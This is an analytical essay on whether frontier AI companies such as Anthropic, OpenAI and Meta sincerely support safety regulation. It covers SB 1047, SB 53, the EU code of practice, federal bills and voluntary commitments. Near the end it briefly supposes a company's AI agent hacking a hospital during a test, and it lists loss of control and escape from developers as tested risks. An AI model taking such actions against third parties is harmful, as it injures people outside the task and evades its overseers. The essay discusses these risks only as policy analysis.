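Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, goes further. He says companies that promise to take an expensive safety measure later renege as soon as they have to pay for it, and he could recall only one exception. Anthropic promised its Level 3 protections in 2023 and later introduced them, which looks like another exception. The facts better support a weaker version of his rule, that companies keep the safety promises that turn out to be affordable.

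### The objection to letting company heads set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says, but does not give Altman or Musk the same credit. He argues that sincerity is not enough. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf also writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

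The stock-market listing is weaker evidence of commercial motive than it looks, because someone who believes the world is safer with Anthropic at the front would list the company for that reason. The listing does increase the pressure to move quickly, since it gives Anthropic money for training and shareholders who want growth.

Karpf makes a more practical objection to the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, whom Amodei compares to bank supervisors. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine banks that misbehave. He says he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator earning $80,000 will sooner or later apply for a job there. If evaluators instead earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he thinks the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf expects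 something like the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

METR's record so far partly rebuts Karpf's criticism. In published reviews, METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. That complaint is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a release.

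Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes the executives' warnings as misdirection. He says they talk about an existential threat as if they were passive witnesses to something that other people should prevent. He has a point even if their fear is genuine, because they are building the models. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

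Critics also distrust proposals for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao call a ruse. Suppose Alder and Birch each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to stop customers leaving for the other. If both halve their spending, neither falls behind, so the customers stay and each saves $5 billion. An exemption would let them agree to this openly.

The companies would save just as much if they were slowing down purely for safety, so the saving does not prove that the request is a ruse. But it is a reason not to let them write the terms themselves. ProMarket raised a similar worry about a defensive coalition formed around Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, warning that it must not become a front for an illegal cartel. It suggested that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review, which would let an official see at least some of the terms.

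### The regulatory capture argument

A company that says it cannot hold back alone has reason to ask for rules that bind its rivals too. Free-market critics think the company seeks such rules for commercial advantage. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, summarises the charge as using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

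Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that the safety rules Amodei wants would benefit Anthropic. The rules would let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller says only rich companies could afford the tests, and a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme. If the rules also held back open-weight models, he says, businesses would have to buy access from companies like Anthropic. He compares the proposal to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic copies.

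Miller is suspicious of Amodei's motives, but his argument doesn't depend on them, because the rule would keep out small companies whether or not the person who proposed it is afraid of AI.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training spending, or applied only to the most capable models.

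A hypothetical example shows how much such exemptions help. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, so the company would pay about 0.008% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would pay 50%. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, as California does for its strictest duties, the start-up would pay nothing. A company just over that threshold would pay about 1%, roughly 130 times Anthropic's share.

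With a good exemption, the cost falls mainly on medium-sized rivals. They may be able to afford 1%, but they could fairly complain about a rule that also required months of testing.

Open-weight developers have a better case, because an exemption based on size may not help them. If a law requires safeguards that a developer can tighten after release, a developer that has given its model away cannot comply, however small it is. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks. Requiring safeguards that can be tightened after release would help Anthropic commercially, but dangerous open-weight models are also hard to recall, so this may be the clearest case of a company profiting from a true argument.

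Kahn doubts that safety rules would destroy competition. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must follow food safety and employment rules. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where the cost of computing power already keeps almost everyone out.

Some free-market writers support some regulation. In an earlier article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the policy researcher Matt Mittelsteadt called national transparency rules "absolutely the way to go". Disclosure-only rules cost less to follow than rules that let officials block a model, but they do less to stop a company that openly takes a large risk.

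Karpf fears that outside testing will be too weak to restrain Anthropic, while Miller fears that it will be burdensome enough to crush Anthropic's rivals. Both could be right if the tests were expensive but easy to pass. Legislators could reduce both problems by having a public body choose the tests and charging each developer according to its revenue.

### "Slow down yourselves"

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Tosin Akintola argued in Reason that AI executives who want regulation could slow down on their own. Akintola noted that Amodei was asking for coordinated international limits while Anthropic prepared to go public.

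The companies reply that if one of them slows down alone, the only effect may be to change who leads. The strength of this reply depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose Alder is three months ahead of Birch, nobody else is close, and Birch keeps working at the same speed. Alder could then pause for less than three months and still be ahead.

| What happens | How much later the first dangerous model arrives |
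|---|---|
| Alder pauses for six weeks | Six weeks |
| Alder pauses for a year | Three months, because Birch then builds it |
| Birch pauses for a year | No later, because Alder builds it on time |

A leading company that stops alone can delay the danger by at most the length of its lead. Akintola's argument works for a short pause, as Anthropic accepted in November when it delayed its own next model. The companies' argument is stronger for a pause of a year, unless the pause persuades rivals or governments to act.

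The claim that somebody else would build the model anyway also faces a moral objection. Most people don't accept that excuse from someone who sells a dangerous product. Thomas supported Anthropic's new policy but acknowledged the ethical case against imposing a serious risk of extinction on the world. A company that took this view might stop even if stopping changed only who was to blame.

Akintola was arguing against regulation, not for a long pause. His argument does not show that voluntary action is enough, because less careful rivals can carry on. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a related difficulty in the same article, saying that any plan must reckon with the "realpolitik of global technological control". This is a problem both for Amodei's treaty and for relying on one American company's restraint.

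### How to tell sincerity from convenience

Sincere people face the same incentives as cynical ones. Lawfare points out that each company may honestly believe it is the most careful and should therefore keep going. The journalist Garrison Lovely goes further, arguing that once people decide the race is better with them in it, they can never decide to leave.

If so, a company's statements reveal little, and outsiders have to look for conduct that a cynical company would avoid. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or merely opportunistic. A sincere company would delay a risky model 60% of the time, and an opportunistic one 20%. If the company delays, the chance that it is sincere rises to:

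0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

Suppose instead that the delay barely disrupts the company's work, perhaps because it was between training runs. An opportunistic company might then announce a delay 50% of the time for the publicity, and the same calculation gives only about 55%. So it matters a lot whether Anthropic's six-week delay interrupted its work.

In August, OpenAI said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. These pauses look expensive for the company. Kahn reports that the attack was only part of the reason for them. OpenAI had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own framework, which calls for a halt at that level. So a policy that OpenAI could have rewritten apparently helped slow it down, though the evidence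 is weaker because the company was also dealing with a public scandal.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in a confrontation with the US Department of War over military use of its models. He has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to do so later. In April he also said that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company. A six-week pause is a start, but few people would call it extended.

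Staff can also act against their own financial interests. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories of the July petition for a slower pace. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. However, signing a petition sacrifices little by itself, and resigning or giving up the shares would be much better evidence.

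Internal documents would be better evidence than rumours because they could show what a company thought before it needed a public explanation. The investor Gavin Baker, for example, said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, but Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". The drafts that Thomas described would be far more useful. Anthropic's public account would become more credible if the early drafts were mostly about careless rivals and unworkable thresholds, while the critics' account would become more credible if they were mostly about the revenue that a pause would cost.

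A company's consistency is easier to check. Habryka, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, says Karnofsky had always described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment, so Karnofsky at least did not invent that view when it became useful. Anthropic as a company was less consistent, because its staff described the policy one way while recruiting and another way after the change.

Amodei's record is mixed. Mowshowitz complained in April that Anthropic's leaders blamed a lack of political will to slow down but had rarely called for a slowdown themselves. Amodei called for one in September, and again in November, after a lawsuit and the administration's refusal of an exemption had made that position less comfortable. By then Anthropic was at or near the front of the race, so a general slowdown might also have protected its position. If he still supported the same limits after Anthropic had fallen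 behind, that would be better evidence of his sincerity.

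## How companies responded to rules that would bind every rival

If a company refuses to limit itself only because its rivals would carry on, it should welcome a law that limits every company. Such a law also removes the antitrust problem.

In the earlier payoff example, Alder and Birch both raced and got 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by pacing. Suppose a law fines any company 3 for racing, and the government catches every offender. If its rival paces, a company now gets 5 − 3 = 2 by racing, which is less than the 3 it gets by pacing. If its rival races, it gets 1 − 3 = −2 by racing, which is less than the 0 it gets by pacing. Both companies therefore pace, and each gets 3 instead of 1.

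A company with these payoffs should lobby for the law if the government will enforce it. If offenders have an even chance of being caught, the expected fine is 1.5 and racing against a pacing rival yields an expected 3.5. Each company then does better by racing when the other paces, so the law no longer keeps both pacing. A company can therefore sincerely want a binding law and still oppose a badly designed one.

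### SB 1047 and the companies' letters

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks.

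OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI because it affects national security, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill in the letter. He pointed out that leaving California would not exempt a company, because the law would apply to any developer doing business in the state.

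In 2023, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That was stricter than SB 1047, which would not have required a developer to get the government's approval before each release, as a licence might. OpenAI's support for licensing is consistent with its opposition to SB 1047 if it cared mainly about which government made the rules.

Meta objected that developers of open-weight models cannot control what other people do with them. This is a real difficulty, and a law that covers every rival does not remove it. Google also raised concerns. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have bound his own AI company, xAI.

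In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. The company objected to a planned new state agency and to penalties before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

Amodei gave a fuller account in December 2026, in a post that appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He says all the large AI companies disliked SB 1047 far more than most legislation, and he thought it had almost no chance unless at least one of them became neutral. For several weeks he spent hours a day drafting alternatives and asking the other companies about their concerns, but they decided the amended version was still too strict. He also says an investor made mafia-style threats against Anthropic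 to make it oppose the bill outright.

Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as the company that tried. But if his account is right, his rivals still opposed the bill after its drafting improved, which is evidence that bad drafting was not their main reason. They may have opposed it because they preferred federal law, a preference no amendment to a state bill could satisfy.

The amendments also made the bill less useful, because the attorney general could have sought penalties only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. The prospect of a fine might make a company more careful, but fining a company after a catastrophe is much worse than preventing the catastrophe. Anthropic accepted a bill that would have bound its rivals, but only after asking for weaker enforcement.

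Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published a month earlier. The code explains how to meet those duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

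The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to assess severe risks, report serious incidents and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as in the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can now examine them.

A company that refuses to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. If it fails, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, whose revenue was about $165 billion in 2024, the maximum would be almost $5 billion, far more than the $1 million per violation allowed under California's SB 53.

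Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all signed the code. Google signed despite warning that it could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets, so a company that complains about a rule may still accept it.

Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties and saying the code went far beyond the act. Competition cannot easily explain the refusal, because Meta's main American rivals had accepted the same duties. Meta may have thought the code would burden it more than them, since it released model weights that it could not recall. It may also have believed that the act itself required less, and refused in order to keep its duties to the legal minimum.

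xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright rules, as harmful to innovation. That made its position unusually easy to interpret, because its objection evidently did not extend to the safety duties. Meta had the same option and did not take it.

### What California and New York gave up

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that new state bills after the fight over SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of that controversy. One of them was SB 53, the California law that makes companies follow their published safety frameworks.

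Even this milder bill became weaker before it passed. Its sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Amodei says Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, but Wiener had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral.

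Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead, but welcomed the law as a step towards harmonised rules after Newsom signed it. Meta also called the law a positive step. These favourable responses are little evidence of whether the companies would accept a binding limit, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own.

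In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which prohibited companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version while asking for a national law.

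In both states, the larger companies became comfortable with regulation once it no longer let the state block a release. SB 53 still did some good. Amodei says its passage helped Anthropic promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key part in an Illinois law he considers the strongest in the country. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

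### Anthropic's call for a power to block releases

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for US rules modelled on aviation safety. Outside experts would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Private evaluators might do the testing, but the government would authorise and inspect them.

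Amodei also used a version of the immature-science argument to explain why Anthropic had previously asked for little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he said, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. Four months earlier, Anthropic had cited ambiguous tests as a reason to drop its own promise to pause.

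The two positions can be reconciled, because a company that adopts a rough rule alone is the only one held back by its false alarms, whereas a regulator can apply the same rule to everyone. But the change means Anthropic no longer regards weak measurement as a reason to avoid binding law altogether.

Amodei says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support blocking releases by law. OpenAI had earlier supported licensing, which complicates this claim because an agency that grants licences can also refuse them. Anthropic can fairly say that it proposed specific tests and grounds for deciding whether to block a release.

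### The leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court first, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

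The draft was weaker than the June proposal in several ways. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas Amodei had suggested that the government authorise and inspect them. Its listed grounds for blocking a model included biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, but not automated research. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

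The requirement for imminent risk is particularly hard to reconcile with what Anthropic says about its own tests. In February the company said it could not show whether the biological risk from its models was low or high. A government lawyer with the same unclear results would have to convince a judge that the danger was real and imminent. In practice, that resembles the rule that lets a developer continue unless somebody proves its model dangerous.

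According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He thought the draft read as though business interests had won.

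Anthropic's explanations of the draft bill differed slightly. A spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described it as a translation of the June framework that did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers would treat any such text as the company's request. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it said was not precise enough.

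In December Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes. He said the part on state laws was too broad and that he had not read the draft, because it was a quick response to congressional offices rather than a serious attempt to pass a bill. That is plausible, but it means he gave far less attention to Anthropic's most detailed proposal for a binding federal law than he had given to SB 1047, a state bill, two years earlier.

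Amodei still defends the use of courts. He argues that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become careless about what it approves, while one that has to justify its decisions may be more rigorous. He gives this as an example of a position that looks self-interested but comes from experience. The argument is strongest when the government has time to prepare a case. As a compromise, officials could be allowed to halt a release immediately but required to justify the halt in court within days.

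### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

On 23 July, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In November, Trahan revised it to set a minimum standard that states could exceed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Two stronger proposals followed within weeks.

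| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Outside auditors | Suspend its development or deployment | Overrides new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | Persuade a federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |
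| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

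OpenAI supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. At that point the bill would have overridden some new state laws, as the think tank FAI explained. OpenAI may have wanted the audits, the relief from state laws, or both. Its response to Trahan's revised bill would help show which, because that version keeps independent testing but does not protect companies from stronger state laws.

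OpenAI was also the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it too would have overridden state laws. In a letter of 16 September published by ARI (2026), a coalition of safety and consumer groups told senators not to eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones, and asked for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies.

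The SAFE AI Act is the best test of the companies' recent statements. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Amodei and OpenAI have asked for similar limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to address pacing and self-improving AI directly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, when the models in question might be several generations old.

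### Amodei's legislative principles

With the five principles in his essay of 30 November, Amodei moved Anthropic closer to these bills. He also corrected the October draft on state laws. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that any federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

Amodei also opposed any weakening of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Companies often ask for legal protection in return for accepting regulation, so this is a concession that could cost his company money. He does not think lawsuits are enough on their own, so he also wants regulation.

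The SAFE AI Act may test how far Anthropic's support for binding rules extends. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If one of Alder's agents hacked a hospital during a test, the approach Amodei supports would require the hospital to show that Alder had failed to take reasonable care. If the bill's final wording made Alder pay even when it had taken such care, Anthropic could oppose that provision without contradicting its principles, although critics would notice that this position would also cost it less.

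In his December post, Amodei said Anthropic would decide whether to support state and federal bills or propose amendments based on how closely the bills matched his five principles. He did not endorse any of the three federal bills by name. He also predicted that people would soon see Anthropic support what it had said it would, and its next few decisions will help show whether he was right.

Dario Amodei's proposals for regulating AI have attracted few allies so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic.

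### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the money spent on lobbying

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which it describes as the five AI developers that have spoken most about regulation. It found a variety of proposals without clear rules. A company commits to very little by calling for regulation in general, because it can still oppose each bill.

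SpaceXAI is not among the five. The clearest evidence of its position is older. Musk supported SB 1047, and xAI signed the European safety chapter. Both involved rules that would also bind larger competitors. Those actions are consistent with sincerely wanting such rules and with hoping they would slow the leaders.

Companies' lobbying reports to Congress show how much they spend, but not what positions they take. For 2024, Meta reported spending about $24.4 million, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. OpenAI's total was nearly seven times what it had spent in 2023. These sums cover lobbying on all federal issues, so much of Meta's total probably concerned social media. They exclude state lobbying, including lobbying on SB 1047.

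Election spending is a better guide to whether companies wanted stricter or lighter rules. Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own group to support California candidates who favoured lighter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

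Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, so his donation does not prove what OpenAI's policy was. But a legislator considering an AI bill in 2026 would have known that he was funding a campaign against strict state rules while the company spoke in favour of independent audits.

### Whether the rules removed the stated objections

The companies' objections to these rules were mostly different from the reasons they give for refusing to limit themselves.

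| Company and rule | Response | Stated objection | Did the rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 1047 | Opposed | Congress should regulate, and companies would leave California | It could not satisfy the first. It largely answered the second by covering developers based elsewhere |
| Meta, SB 1047 | Opposed | Developers cannot control how others use open-weight models | Partly. Amendments made others responsible for some heavily modified models |
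| Anthropic, SB 1047 | Cautious support after amendments | Penalties before harm, and a new state agency | Mostly, once legislators had changed the bill |
| Google, EU code | Signed | Slower development, and exposure of trade secrets | No, but Google accepted the code anyway |
| Meta, EU code | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and duties beyond the AI Act | No, although Meta remained bound by the act |
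| xAI, EU code | Signed the safety chapter | Copyright and other non-safety duties | Yes, because it could leave those chapters out |
| OpenAI, FRONTIER Act (July) | Backed independent audits | None to the audits. It had earlier wanted federal rules | Yes, and the bill also limited new state laws |

None of the objections in the table is that a careless domestic rival would get ahead, which makes sense if the rules had dealt with that problem. But a company worried mainly about its rivals should have been noticeably keener on these laws than on promises it would keep alone. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 even though it would have bound their competitors too, so competition was at most one of several obstacles for them.

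Anthropic does better on this test. It supported SB 1047 in its final form, endorsed SB 53 before it became law and later asked for a power to block releases. Its record is weaker on details, because it asked for softer enforcement in 2024 and its 2026 draft would have made models hard to block.

### Federal rules, foreign rivals and cheap support

A preference for federal rules could explain much of OpenAI's record. Complying with fifty different state laws would be expensive, and Congress has more expertise on national security. A company with this preference would oppose state bills and support federal ones, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2026.

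Events in 2025 fit this explanation less well. In March, OpenAI proposed that the federal government protect AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging senators to ban state AI regulation for ten years. The ban included no federal rules to replace the state ones. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Companies that only wanted one national standard did not need to remove state laws before federal ones existed.

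Foreign rivals are a better reason to oppose some laws than others. California and the EU can regulate a Chinese developer that does business in their markets, but they cannot stop it from training a model at home or publishing the weights. If a foreign company keeps racing while the law makes Alder and Birch pace, their payoffs might fall from 3 to 0.5 each. Both would then prefer the unregulated race, where each gets 1.

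The argument about foreign competition applies mainly to laws that slow development. A two-week audit gives a foreign rival very little advantage, and a duty to publish a safety framework gives it almost none. Foreign competition therefore cannot explain much of the resistance to audits in SB 53. It could justify caution about the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act, though Amodei and OpenAI have both asked for such limits despite competition from China.

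A company may also support a bill because it expects the bill to fail. Suppose a law would cost a hypothetical company, Alder, $500 million, and supporting it would earn Alder goodwill worth $20 million. If Alder's support raises the chance of passage by 2 percentage points, the expected cost is $10 million (0.02 × $500 million), so Alder should endorse the law even though it dislikes it. If its support raises the chance by 20 points, the expected cost is $100 million, and Alder should stay quiet.

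By this measure, the companies' choices in 2024 are strong evidence. Amodei thought one large company's neutrality could change the outcome for SB 1047, but none stayed neutral. OpenAI risked less with its endorsement in September 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Senate talks still seemed a long way from a deal in October.

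Companies have had more to lose by supporting binding rules since the November elections. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their leaders want to pass an AI bill, but the White House may be unreceptive, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

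Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. A large AI company that publicly backed a strong bill could help win some of those votes, and would have to expect that the bill might pass.

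## Promises that companies have accepted, and how they were designed

Until Congress passes such a law, most new limits on frontier AI companies will be voluntary. Felstead takes the antitrust obstacle seriously but thinks policymakers could create a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for collusion. Careful design might also reduce the other three obstacles. For example, a company risks less by promising to pause for twelve weeks under inspection than by promising to pause until its models are safe.

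A well-designed promise must specify who checks that the company keeps it, who can withdraw it, and what happens if the company breaks it. The first large set of promises that AI companies made to a government, in 2023, specified none of these.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find dangerous weaknesses, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and publishing safety results. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same subjects.

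In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Each of the 16 companies scored a point for every question where documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did especially badly on the three of the 30 questions that covered protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero on those questions.

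A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. If Alder, the invented AI company, guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it, Alder scores zero, while its rival Birch could get full marks for a detailed web page that nobody has checked. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves. Some of the low scorers also develop few models of their own. The companies' real record on security is therefore probably better than 17%, but outsiders can't tell how much better.

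The scores also cannot show what the commitments changed. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. They may have taken the promises more seriously than the others, or they may have more staff to write about work they would have done anyway. The scores are also hard to interpret because the original wording covered only models more powerful than the best available in July 2023, such as GPT-4. A company that never built such a model could have said it had nothing to do.

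Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also want commitments that suit each kind of company, and a public account of what each company did, perhaps after six months.

### Who checks the promises of 2026

The main promises that companies made or extended in 2026 differ a good deal in who checks them, but companies can withdraw from any of them.

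| Promise | Who checks it | Who can withdraw it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Reviewers whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Public criticism from the reviewers |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, who would notice if they lost access | The company that admits them | Public criticism from the evaluators |
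| Anthropic's 14-day limit on using new models in research | Embedded evaluators could check it | Anthropic, which calls it an experiment | Damage to its reputation |
| Anthropic's statement that it expects to pause if rivals do | Nobody yet | Anthropic | Very little, because rivals would have to pause first |
| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Each company | Damage to its reputation and its relations with the government |
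| Paris Call | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Each signer | Damage to its reputation |

None of these promises carries its own fine. But a company that broke one while publicly claiming to keep it could face a deception claim, so the more specific promises have some legal force.

### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Under its current policy, it must obtain a full outside review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but that review may be private.

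Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum by letting METR review its February and August reports. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a survey of its own staff to show that automated research posed little risk. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

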